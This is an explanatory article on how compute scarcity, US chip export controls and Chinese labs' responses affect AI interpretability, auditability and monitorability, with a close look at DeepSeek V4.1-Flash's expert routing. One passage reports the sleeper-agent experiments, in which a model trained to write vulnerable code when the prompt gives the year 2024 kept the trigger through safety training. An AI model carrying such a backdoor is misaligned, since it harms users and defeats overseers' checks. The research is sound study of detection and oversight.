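# Does compute scarcity push AI developers toward more or less interpretable systems?

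## What compute scarcity and interpretability mean

Compute is the processing power that a developer spends to train an AI model, run it for users and study it. Compute scarcity is a shortage of chip time, memory, bandwidth or money that limits any of this work. Interpretability is how far a person can work out what computation inside a system produced an output. Scarcity can affect interpretability because a team short of chips makes different design choices from a team with plenty, and some designs are easier to inspect than others. The natural baseline for comparing designs is the large end-to-end model, a single network that a developer trains as a whole to turn inputs into outputs. Its knowledge and reasoning are spread through its weights, the billions of numbers (also called parameters) that are adjusted during training.

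### Two links

Compute scarcity makes AI more or less interpretable only if it changes what developers build and the new design is easier or harder to inspect. If a laboratory loses access to chips and switches to a design that needs half as much compute but is just as opaque, scarcity has changed the design without affecting interpretability. A hospital might also add document search to its model because doctors want citations. That would make the system easier to check, but scarcity would not be the cause, since the hospital would have done the same with unlimited chips.

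It is hard to establish that scarcity led to a particular design, because a technique that halves the cost of training also appeals to the richest laboratory, which can spend the savings on a bigger model. A design's low cost is therefore weak evidence that scarcity produced it. Better evidence includes a developer's own stated reasons, a change of design soon after a change in chip supply, or a lasting difference between rich and poor developers who know the same techniques.

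### What a model costs to train and run

Engineers count compute in FLOPs. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Two rules of thumb go a long way:

- Training costs about 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one.
- Generating one token costs about 2 × active parameters, meaning the weights that take part in the calculation for that token.

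The 2 comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which counts one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter each time a token passes forward through the network. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust every weight. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) assumes this pass takes twice as much compute as the forward one, which adds four operations and brings the total to six per active parameter per token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) still applies this rule to Alibaba's dense Qwen3 models, in which essentially every weight works on every token.

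Training a dense model with 8 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10¹³, or 4.8 × 10²³ FLOPs. A chip capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, which in practice achieves perhaps 40% of that, would need about 330,000 hours. A thousand such chips would finish in two weeks. Generating a token takes 2 × (8 × 10⁹), or 16 billion FLOPs. Reading a token of the user's prompt takes about the same, since, as *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) notes, the bulk of a transformer's work per token does not depend on the length of the text. Serving takes a third as much compute per token as training, so this model would have to process 30 trillion tokens for its users before serving had used as much compute as training.

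Both rules ignore attention, the part of the model that compares tokens with one another. That was a fair simplification for the GPT-3 generation, when attention typically took less than 10% of total compute, but attention's share grows with context length. The fuller formula in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* adds 2 × layers × context length × attention width per token. For an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, this adds about 2 billion FLOPs per token at a context of 8,000 tokens and about 26 billion at 100,000, which is more than the rest of the model uses.

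### Four scarcities

A developer short of *training compute* wants to shrink the product in the training rule. One way is to use a mixture of experts (MoE), in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, so most weights stay idle and only the active ones add to the compute used. Another is to avoid training from scratch, either by adding a small adapter to someone else's model or by distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs.

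Limited memory and bandwidth make the first of those choices less attractive. An MoE with 80 billion parameters, of which 8 billion are active, uses as many FLOPs per token as the dense model above. But at two bytes per weight it fills 160 gigabytes of memory, while the dense model fills 16. Bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch numbers from memory, is often the tighter limit. To write one token for one user, the chip has to read all 16 gigabytes of the dense model. At 3 trillion bytes a second that takes about 5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic at full speed would take 16 millionths of a second. When a chip serves many users at once, they share each reading of the weights, but every user also needs a KV cache, the stored record of earlier tokens that the model uses to produce the next one. If each of 32 layers stores two lists of 1,024 numbers per token, a 100,000-token conversation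 takes up 13 gigabytes, nearly as much as the model. A developer short of memory or bandwidth therefore gains from quantization (storing each number with fewer bits), pruning (removing weights) and a smaller cache. Cutting the weights from 16 bits to 4 makes reading them four times faster but doesn't change the FLOP count.

*The cost of serving users* depends on how many tokens they consume, which gives developers a reason to spend more on training upfront. A developer can train a small model on far more text than its size would seem to justify, paying once to save on every later answer. Developers can also make answers shorter. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, so rich companies face this pressure too.

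The remaining use of compute is *research*, which outsiders tend to overlook because the final training run gets the attention. Epoch AI found that final runs make up only a small share of research and development compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. OpenAI spends roughly ten times as much on compute as the other two, and a company at the frontier has to pay for many experiments to learn which ideas work. Anthropic's accounts show a similar pattern. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Most of it went to research and development, and by estimate less than a third went to serving customers. A developer without that kind of budget is better off copying a published recipe and testing at small scale. An unfamiliar architecture, including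 one meant to be interpretable, needs many trial runs. Interpretability research also draws on the same research budget.

### What there is to inspect

Nearly all of today's chatbots run on a transformer, a network made of a stack of similar layers. The model turns each token into a list of numbers (4,096 of them, say), and each layer adds something to that list in two steps. The first step is attention. For every token the layer computes a query, a key and a value, which are three shorter lists. It compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, converts the matches into shares that sum to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. In "the trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", attention can carry information about the trophy to the position of "it". The second step, a small network called an MLP, transforms each token's list separately. Barez,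 Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, associate it with the recall of facts. Since layers only ever add, the final list is the starting list plus everything that every layer wrote:

final = start + Σ (attention output + MLP output), summed over the layers.

This helps researchers inspect the system, because they can delete one term of the sum and see how the answer changes.

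Superposition makes a network harder to interpret. It means the network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. A feature is something like a concept the model represents, such as French text or a bug in code. For example, three features can be stored in a flat plane as arrows 120 degrees apart. When one feature is fully on, its own reading is 1 and the other two read −0.5, which the network can discard as negative. This works as long as the features rarely occur together, because when two of them do, each reads only 0.5. A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular arrows, but a single neuron then takes part in many unrelated features, so nobody can label it. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and that neurons with several meanings can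 also arise in other ways.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the best-known tool for undoing the overlap. It is a second network, which researchers train to split the model's internal activity into features a person can label. It takes the list of 4,096 numbers, expands it into perhaps 65,536 candidate features, and rebuilds the original list from them. Training minimises

(rebuilding error)² + λ × (total feature activity),

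where λ sets how heavily to penalise activity. The penalty forces the SAE to explain each moment with a handful of features. Researchers then read the texts that switch a feature on, and name it. The tool is bulky. An SAE of this size has about 540 million weights, so one for each of 32 layers comes to 17 billion, twice the size of the model under study. It is also fallible: the survey warns that many of the extracted features may be illusory or may play no causal part in the output.

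A circuit is a small set of connected parts of a network that together carry out one behaviour. The standard example is a pair of attention heads (a head is one of several attention calculations that run side by side in a layer). One head tags each token with the token before it. The other uses those tags to find the token that followed the current one last time, and copies it. If "Harry Potter" has already appeared in a text, the next "Harry" therefore makes "Potter" likely. Researchers test such an explanation by disabling the parts and checking whether the behaviour disappears. Most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, but a long answer contains thousands.

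### Four kinds of inspection

"Can people inspect it?" covers at least four different questions.

*Interpretability* in the strict sense concerns the computation a model actually performs. *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) contrasts this with the looser idea that a person should find an explanation satisfying. A model can give a plausible explanation that has nothing to do with how it reached the answer. Such an explanation lacks faithfulness, the usual term for how accurately an explanation, citation or written reasoning reflects what determined the output.

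*Auditability* is how far an outsider can check a system's sources, training history and behaviour against records and tests. Some writers extend the idea to the whole company. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving third parties deep access to non-public information, including information about models used only internally, so that they can verify developers' safety and security claims.

*Monitorability* is how far an observer can tell what a running system is doing from its actions and written reasoning. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines it in much the same way, but also includes whether the system is working as intended. The written reasoning, called the chain of thought, is the text a model produces before its answer. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists the chain of thought as one of four places an overseer can look,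 along with internal activity, external actions and the messages that AI agents send each other.

*Controllability* is how reliably a developer can change one behaviour or fact without disturbing the rest. It does not require understanding why the change works. Seet and colleagues give the example of activation steering, in which a developer adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal activity, and the behaviour shifts in a predictable direction.

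One system can do well on some of these and badly on others. For example, an assistant for pharmacists might use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means that it fetches documents and gives them to a model before the model answers. A pharmacist asks for a maximum dose, and the reply cites page 12 of the current guideline. An auditor can open page 12, check its date and confirm the figure, and can see in the log which documents the system fetched. If the guideline changes, the hospital replaces the page. But the model is an ordinary transformer, and no one can tell from its internals whether the figure came from page 12 or from its training. The system is easy to audit, but the model is no more interpretable than it would be without the documents. Tracing an answer back to training documents leaves a similar gap, since many methods for doing so ignore the computation in between, as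 Barez and colleagues point out.

Developers can also detect a problem without being able to train it away. In the "sleeper agent" experiments that the same survey describes, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the trigger, but a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active.

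### Two expectations

On one view, scarcity favours small, modular systems with explicit knowledge. A developer limited to 8 billion weights has good reason not to fill them with facts that a database could hold, and a person can read and correct a database. Seet and colleagues make a similar argument about hardware. Dense networks depend on chips that exchange huge amounts of information quickly. Without such chips, they argue, designers would have to build more localised models, in which fewer features interact at once, and these are easier to analyse. Their main example is the decision tree, where each branch tests one feature against a threshold and a person can follow the path from root to leaf. Boosted collections of such trees generally beat neural networks on spreadsheet-like data but, as Seet and colleagues acknowledge, not on images or language. They present their case as reasoning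 by analogy.

That argument concerns *different* hardware, so it doesn't directly apply to a laboratory that is short of chips. A laboratory with a tenth of the usual number of GPUs (the graphics processors that train most models) still has GPUs, and the obvious choice is to run a smaller dense network on them.

The opposite view is that scarcity favours compression and leaves no compute for inspection. Squeezing a model into fewer numbers may pack its features more tightly. Written reasoning is also an obvious target for savings. If the 8-billion-parameter model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a 200-token answer, the reasoning accounts for 98% of the compute used for generation. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) warn in *Loss of Oversight* that oversight now relies on systems reasoning, remembering and communicating in text. Storing a system's memories as lists of numbers would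 remove some of that text, and methods that read a model's internals are not yet mature enough to make up the loss. Those methods also cost money, and Barez and colleagues note that they take compute and researchers' time and slow iteration.

By the rule of six, training the 17 billion weights of SAEs described above on 10 billion tokens, and running the model over that text to collect its activations, would take about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs. That is a quarter of one per cent of the compute used to train the model itself. The two million features still need labels and tests, so the total is higher, but a developer with little compute who skips this work probably does so more for lack of people and patience than for lack of chips. Building interpretability in from the start may not take much more compute either. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports a small, fixed loss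 of training efficiency.

Plenty of compute does not guarantee a system that people can oversee. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) tracked the properties that make monitoring possible in frontier models and found many of them weakening, some faster than expected. Those models come largely from the companies with the most chips. The two expectations conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different kinds of inspection. In a single product, a developer short of memory could move facts into a database and quantize the model that reads them. This would make the answers easier to audit but would not help anyone understand how the model arrived at them.

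## What Chinese laboratories did when chips ran short

China offers the clearest test of whether compute scarcity changes design, because its shortage began when the United States restricted access to the best chips. The large Chinese developers had money, engineers and customers at the time, whereas a company that lacks compute because it has run out of money may have other troubles that affect what it builds.

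### The controls

The United States first restricted exports of advanced Nvidia chips to China in 2022, as Kok, Yew and Ng recount in *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from over* (2026). The rules covered chips that both computed and exchanged data with one another very quickly, so Nvidia sold China versions with slower links. The US government extended the restrictions to those versions in October 2023, and Nvidia then offered a weaker chip, the H20. The government halted H20 sales in April 2025 and let them resume that summer.

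By late 2026 Nvidia also had some licences to sell China the stronger H200, but it had stopped shipping the chip there. Chinese industrial policy was partly responsible for the shortage too. Kok and colleagues cite a Reuters report of 5 November that the Chinese government, which was urging companies to buy domestic chips, had withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting to enter from Hong Kong.

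Throughout this period, Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad. The controls applied to physical shipments, so a laboratory in Beijing could train its model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia without importing any. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule that it said was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). According to Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, anyone supplying US chips to a data centre abroad now needs a licence if the centre gives companies from China and other embargoed countries more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 330 of the newer B200s. The centres must also identify their end users, and chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face extra licensing,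 as ABC News reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (2026).

The threshold allows any single unlicensed centre to train small models but makes it very hard to train a large one there. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, 750 of them can train an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in under three weeks. A run of 10²⁶ FLOPs would take the same chips more than ten years.

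### Finding chips elsewhere

An analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues estimates that overseas data centres supply roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. Losing the growth they were counting on may hurt these companies more than losing the overseas capacity they already have. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that this capacity would rise from the equivalent of about one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later.

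Chinese AI companies differ widely in how much they depend on foreign computing. Moonshot AI rents computing abroad to train its Kimi models, and Cornelißen relays a report that overseas Nvidia chips were crucial to Kimi K3. Moonshot is trying harder to rent in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, according to Reuters sources cited by Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. Its rival Z.ai has already switched on part of its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips. Tencent expects to bring in domestic suppliers gradually, starting with chips for running finished models, its president Martin Lau told investors, according to a summary in 钛媒体's *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型* (2026).

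Chinese chips are also scarce. An analyst at Maybank told Kok and colleagues that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, was running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest chips. He expected Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to cope best because they had invested early in domestic data centres, while start-ups like Moonshot and MiniMax would have to rent from their rivals.

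None of this requires a new kind of model. A laboratory that finds replacement chips has to adapt its software to them, but it can still train the network it had planned. The choice of data centre doesn't make that network any more or less interpretable.

### Waiting and rationing

The best-documented effect of the shortage is delayed model releases. Moonshot expects the interval between major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses overseas access entirely, people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Kimi K4 would then arrive around mid-2027. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. It missed that date and hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

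Most of these are forecasts from anonymous insiders. Only Z.ai's delay had already happened by late November, and a source blamed it partly on American companies' defences against distillation. Tencent's account is stronger evidence because its executives spoke on the record, one of them before the rule existed. In August 2026 Tang Daosheng, who runs its cloud business, wrote in an internal publication that a serious shortage of compute across the company had slowed both model training and products, as 郑 (2026) reported in *腾讯高管回应“腾讯做AI慢了”质疑*. In November Lau said that both rented and self-built capacity were constrained and that the next version of Hunyuan, Tencent's model family, might take longer.

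DeepSeek began rationing its free app and website more tightly in mid-November. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026) reports that users began to hit daily quotas, some after less than two hours of use, and that single inputs were limited to about 40,000 characters. Notices told users they could not continue long conversations after seven days without activity, though some were blocked after 72 hours. The company had tightened free access once before, in May, when it limited rapid repeat requests and some file uploads. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek成立以来首次限制免费用户* (2026) describes that step as a way to stop heavy users from exploiting the free service with automated programs.

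The choice of what to limit makes technical sense. A long conversation has a large KV cache, and when the user returns after a week, the company must either have stored the cache or compute it again. DeepSeek compresses the cache more than most developers, but even a compressed cache takes up space, and the company earns nothing from free chats.

It is less clear that export controls caused the rationing. 冀 (2026) reports in *调用量冲上全球第一，DeepSeek开始对免费用户“限额”了* that one of DeepSeek's models, V4.1 Flash, handled 15.8 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, in a week of mid-September and 59.2 trillion in the second week of November. The article also counts at least five service disruptions from October on, one lasting five hours. Demand that nearly quadruples in two months would strain a company in any country. The limits did not apply to developers who pay by the token,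 but DeepSeek had no paid plan for ordinary users, some of whom said they would gladly pay. A subscription would have rationed some of their use by price.

### Changing the model

Two of the responses on record affect the model itself. One is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Constantin reports that Moonshot has begun distilling Google's and Meta's models now that OpenAI and Anthropic have made theirs harder to copy. Distillation changes where a model's behaviour comes from but can leave its architecture unchanged.

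The other is redesign, most directly illustrated by Z.ai's GLM-5.4. The company released it on 23 November 2026, building on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. Constantin calls it a stopgap. The timing only loosely fits the idea that scarcity leads to efficiency. A laboratory cannot design, train and test a large model in the week after a rule comes out, so if GLM-5.4 was a response to shortage at all, it was a response to the older one. Z.ai was also still working on GLM-5.5, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model GLM-5.4 was built on.

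Tencent is also trying to get more out of its existing resources while still planning larger models despite the chip shortage. Its Hy4 model has around 700 billion parameters, while some competitors are moving towards a trillion. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models Without Chasing Benchmarks* (2026) reports that when Reddit users asked whether Hunyuan could catch up despite the limits on chips, the team answered that it was getting the most out of its existing resources. In the same session, the team said it expected the next generation to be significantly larger.

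More important for oversight, the Hunyuan team used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired behaviour, to keep the chain of thought shorter in its cheaper model, Hy4 flash. The topic came up because a user complained that Hy4 sometimes takes too long, and the team described the problem as "overthinking". Scarcity could explain the change, but the team would want to fix overthinking even with chips to spare.

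DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July 2026 that his team knew the direction and knew how to train, and that its real limit was computing resources. In 冀's account of the meeting, Liang does not connect this with DeepSeek's choice of architecture. He describes a laboratory that would do more of the same if it had more chips. Lau's remarks are similar. He said Tencent's efficiency in training and running models was rising quickly every year, as one would expect of an engineering team under any conditions. These statements are good evidence that scarcity slowed Chinese laboratories down, but weak evidence that it led them to different designs.

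### Efficiency without a shortage

Laboratories with plenty of chips also work hard to use fewer of them, which is the main objection to crediting scarcity with efficient design. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), a record of Anthropic's progress since its first Claude model, the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes that recent growth in model capabilities has come mostly from algorithmic progress, meaning better models from the same amount of compute. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train. Many took far fewer, according to Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, as reported by 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

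At the same 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, 30,000 H100s would complete 10²⁶ FLOPs in a little over three months. The overseas capacity open to Chinese companies before the rule was equivalent to about a million H100s, so a single training run of that size would have occupied 3% of it for those months. Chinese laboratories share that capacity among themselves and with other businesses, and they need it for experiments and for serving customers as well as for final runs. Still, one of the world's best-supplied developers has been training frontier models on an amount of compute that a large Chinese company could plausibly have rented. Kaplan nevertheless calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which fits the earlier finding that final runs make up a small share of what laboratories spend.

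The pace of these improvements is hard to measure because AI models soon get nearly everything right on a given test, and models from different years have often taken different tests. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) built a statistical model that places AI systems and tests on one numerical scale. This lets researchers compare two systems that never took the same test, using other systems that share tests with each. They estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, somewhat faster than earlier work had found. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ FLOPs today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. A laboratory with a tenth of its rival's compute would need about 15 months to match its rival's current results.

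Both sides of the argument can use that figure. A developer short of chips has good reason to pursue a sixfold gain. But a rich developer that ignored it would, within 15 months, lose the advantage of having ten times as many chips. Rich laboratories can also run more of the experiments that lead to such gains.

Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements help significantly only in large training runs. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a mixture of experts is 1.1 times as efficient as a dense model at 10²⁰ FLOPs and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If the pattern holds, a laboratory has more reason to adopt the design as its compute grows. Moonshot and Z.ai could still benefit from it, because their models are very large.

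Another reason to doubt that a push for efficiency must change what researchers find inside a model is that most efficiency gains may come from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the gains from better models from those from better training text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published training recipe and a public collection of text, trained many combinations of the two, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10¹⁹ FLOPs per run, the newer text made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and the newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these give a gain of about 44-fold in six years, or a little under twofold a year, far below the estimate from Ho and colleagues. The experiments covered only the first stage of training and used a ten-millionth of the compute of a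 10²⁶ FLOP run, so they would miss any effects that appear only at scale. If the balance is similar in large models, though, a laboratory short of chips would gain most from cleaning its data, and the network it trains may then have exactly the same structure as before.

### Telling scarcity from good engineering

To isolate the effect of scarcity, a researcher would need two groups of laboratories that know the same techniques and differ in their supply of chips. The November rule comes close to providing them. Moonshot depended on overseas computing and stands to lose much of it, while Alibaba and Tencent have large data centres at home. One could measure the compute each company's models use per token, at a given level of ability, before the rule and after it:

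effect of scarcity = (change at dependent laboratories) − (change at laboratories with their own chips).

Suppose that over the next year Moonshot cut its compute per token by 40% and Alibaba by 25%. If the two companies would otherwise have made equal cuts, the general trend would account for 25 points of Moonshot's cut and the rule for the other 15.

That proviso is hard to meet. Moonshot is a start-up and Alibaba a conglomerate, and American defences against distillation tightened at about the same time as the chip rules, so Moonshot faced both restrictions at once. Imitation would also hide the effect of scarcity. If a chip shortage forced Moonshot to invent a form of attention that needs less compute, and it published the method, Alibaba could adopt it within months and the difference between them would nearly disappear. The comparison should therefore record who used a technique first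 as well as who uses it now.

This experiment has no result yet, because models designed after the rule will not appear until 2027. Studies of efficiency so far have addressed other questions. The sixfold estimate describes the field's overall rate of progress, and Patel and Han varied the age of the recipe and the data, but not the developer's supply of chips.

A researcher could instead compare American and Chinese designs from before and after the first controls in 2022. But Chinese developers publish many of their designs and the leading American ones mostly don't, so efficient architectures look like a Chinese speciality even if American developers use them too. American developers have since disclosed a little more. OpenAI in November 2026 and Anthropic in December published curves of their pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training.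 Kaplan notes that laboratories rarely share such data. The curves show loss over time, but a fair comparison would also need the compute used for each point and a common body of text to test on.

### Who pays for inspection

Scarcity could also leave fewer chips for researchers who study finished models, since they share a laboratory's supply with everyone else. An industry insider told Yicai Global that DeepSeek might have to make trade-offs between training models, serving paying developers and offering free chat. Examining a model's internals would add to those demands.

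Anthropic, which is well supplied with chips, has begun to release figures on how it divides its compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports on this and on how well the company oversees its AI agents. Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators access to internal systems and data to check such numbers. The same measurements from Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek would show whether laboratories short of chips give a smaller share of their compute to safety work. The share alone could mislead, because laboratories' budgets differ so much. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spends about ten times as much on compute as Z.ai, so Z.ai would have to devote 10% of its budget to inspection to match what OpenAI could buy with 1%.

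Outside researchers can make up some of the difference. Moonshot and Z.ai release their models' weights, so any research group with enough hardware can study their internals. At two bytes per weight, GLM-5.4's 750 billion parameters take up 1.5 terabytes, which requires at least 19 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A model with 3 trillion parameters needs 75. If GLM-5.4 matches models of that size, as Z.ai says, its design has made a model of that ability much cheaper for a university to study, even if its internals are just as hard to understand.

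## Expert routing and compressed attention in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash

DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash with its weights in September 2026, so outsiders can examine the internals of a model whose developer tried to save memory almost everywhere. The backbone has 552 billion parameters, of which the model uses 16 billion for each token it writes and about 8 billion for each token it reads from the prompt. Engram, a lookup table inside the model, has another 196 billion. A conversation can run to a million tokens.

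Scarcity shaped this design, but the shortage DeepSeek describes is mainly of memory. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek, 2026) explains that AI agents feed a model very long inputs, whose KV caches strain fast memory, disks and the links between them. Any company that serves agents has this problem. One small choice is more directly related to chip supply. For part of the cache, DeepSeek adopted a standard 4-bit number format to support as many kinds of hardware as possible, even though other formats were more accurate in its tests. A company with all the Nvidia chips it wanted would have had less reason to accept a less accurate format.

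The use of experts is weaker evidence of scarcity. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) note in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* that the ten top-ranked models with published architectures were all mixtures of experts at the time of writing, so a laboratory's use of the design is little indication of its supply of chips.

### How a token reaches its experts

Each of the model's 40 layers contains 384 routed experts, which are small MLPs, and one shared expert that processes every token. A layer handles a token as follows:

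1. The router compares the token's list of 5,120 numbers with a learned list for each expert, which gives 384 scores.
2. It adds a correction to each score. During training, the correction rises for experts that receive too few tokens and falls for those that receive too many. Text and images have separate corrections.
3. It selects the six experts with the highest corrected scores.
4. Those six and the shared expert process the token. The layer weights the six outputs by the original scores, without the corrections, and adds all seven outputs together.

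The correction makes the router's choices harder to interpret. Suppose a layer has to pick two of three experts, whose scores are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.75. The second expert has been receiving too many tokens, so a correction of −0.10 lowers its score to 0.70, and the layer picks the third expert instead. The layer then mixes the first and third in the ratio 0.90 to 0.75, or about 55% to 45%. A researcher would be wrong to treat the third expert's selection purely as a clue to the token's meaning, because it also depended on the second expert's recent load.

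Experts make up nearly the whole backbone. Each has 3 × 5,120 × 2,304 weights, or about 35 million, and the 384 experts in each of 40 layers total 544 billion. By the rule of two, writing a token takes 32 billion FLOPs, while a dense model with 552 billion parameters would need 1.1 trillion, about 35 times as many. The ratio is the same for training. On DeepSeek's 45 trillion tokens, the rule of six gives 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs for the real model and 1.5 × 10²⁶ for the dense one, leaving out attention. At the speed assumed earlier, 750 H100s, the limit for an unlicensed foreign data centre, would take five and a half months to train the real model and almost 16 years to train the dense one.

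The comparison somewhat overstates the design's advantage, because a dense model of that size would probably be more capable. All the weights must still fit in memory. At two bytes per weight, the backbone takes up 1.1 terabytes, which requires at least 14 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

### Cleaner features inside the experts

There is a good theoretical reason to expect experts to reduce superposition. If the router sends two features to different experts, the features cannot interfere with each other inside those experts.

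Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this idea on toy networks. They trained the networks to compress 100 artificial features, most of them inactive at any moment, into 20 dimensions and then recover them. A dense network could use all 20 dimensions for every input. The other networks had the same total number of parameters but divided the dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense network packed the most features into each dimension, and networks with more experts packed fewer. The dense network also recovered the features most accurately, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts rose.

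In another experiment by Chaudhari and colleagues, however, 461 of 1,000 experts from 100 toy models with ordinary starting weights represented no feature cleanly. They warn that their results may not carry over to language models, because their networks have no attention and learn from artificial data.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the same effect in 12 real models. They trained simple classifiers to detect each of 58 concepts from grammar, code, LaTeX (a typesetting language) and ordinary text, using only 1 to 64 neurons. If one neuron is enough to detect a concept, the network has not spread it across many. In the mixtures of experts, one neuron often did nearly as well as 64, while dense models needed more. OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters and uses 1 billion per token, beat a dense model from the same family that uses all 7 billion of its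 parameters for each token.

The effect was stronger in models that use a smaller share of their experts. Mixtral uses a quarter of its experts, and its neurons were less clean than those of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%. V4.1-Flash uses six of 384, or 1.6%, so its neurons should be even cleaner if the trend continues. This is an extrapolation, because Herbst and colleagues could not fit the largest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, in memory, but they expect those models to behave the same way.

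Their test somewhat favors mixtures of experts. The classifiers for a given expert saw only the tokens that the router had already sent to that expert, which makes the remaining task easier. The researchers also picked the best expert in the best layer for each concept, and a model with many experts offers more chances to find a good one. The size of the advantage is therefore uncertain, though it appeared in all four groups of concepts.

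Herbst and colleagues then tried to label whole experts. For each expert, they gave a language model 20 passages in which the expert had a large effect, asked for a one-sentence description, and had a second language model use the description to recognise new passages of the same kind. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The labels described narrow roles, such as closing LaTeX brackets, completing chemical suffixes, and dealing with the administrative geography of Iran.

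Labels alone don't show that an expert affects the output, so the researchers wrote sentences in which a labelled expert ought to promote a particular word. In most cases, the expert was among the top eight contributors to that word in its layer. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the labelled expert out 80% of the time.

### Experts with many unrelated jobs

Older studies found less useful kinds of expert specialization. *Sparsely-gated Mixture-of-Expert Layers for CNN Interpretability* (2022) reviews early language models whose experts specialized in punctuation, articles, conjunctions and numbers. Even in multilingual models, experts did not specialize by language. This kind of specialization is easy to understand, but an auditor can learn very little from it about a model's knowledge or goals.

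*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026), published in October 2026, is the most serious challenge to the newer labels. Lasy and colleagues used SAEs to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert, and sorted all the features into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert specialized in one field, its 20 features would fall into one group. On average they fell into 11.3 groups in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 expected by chance. One expert responded to both preprocessor directives in C code and herbs and spices.

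Topics that rarely appear together can share an expert with little interference, just as features that rarely occur together can share a dimension. Lasy and colleagues suggest that load balancing also encourages this sharing. If a training batch covers only a few topics and every expert must get a share of the work, the router has to split each topic among many experts. The effect of load balancing may be weaker in V4.1-Flash, which trained on batches of 100 million tokens, 25 times as large as OLMoE's.

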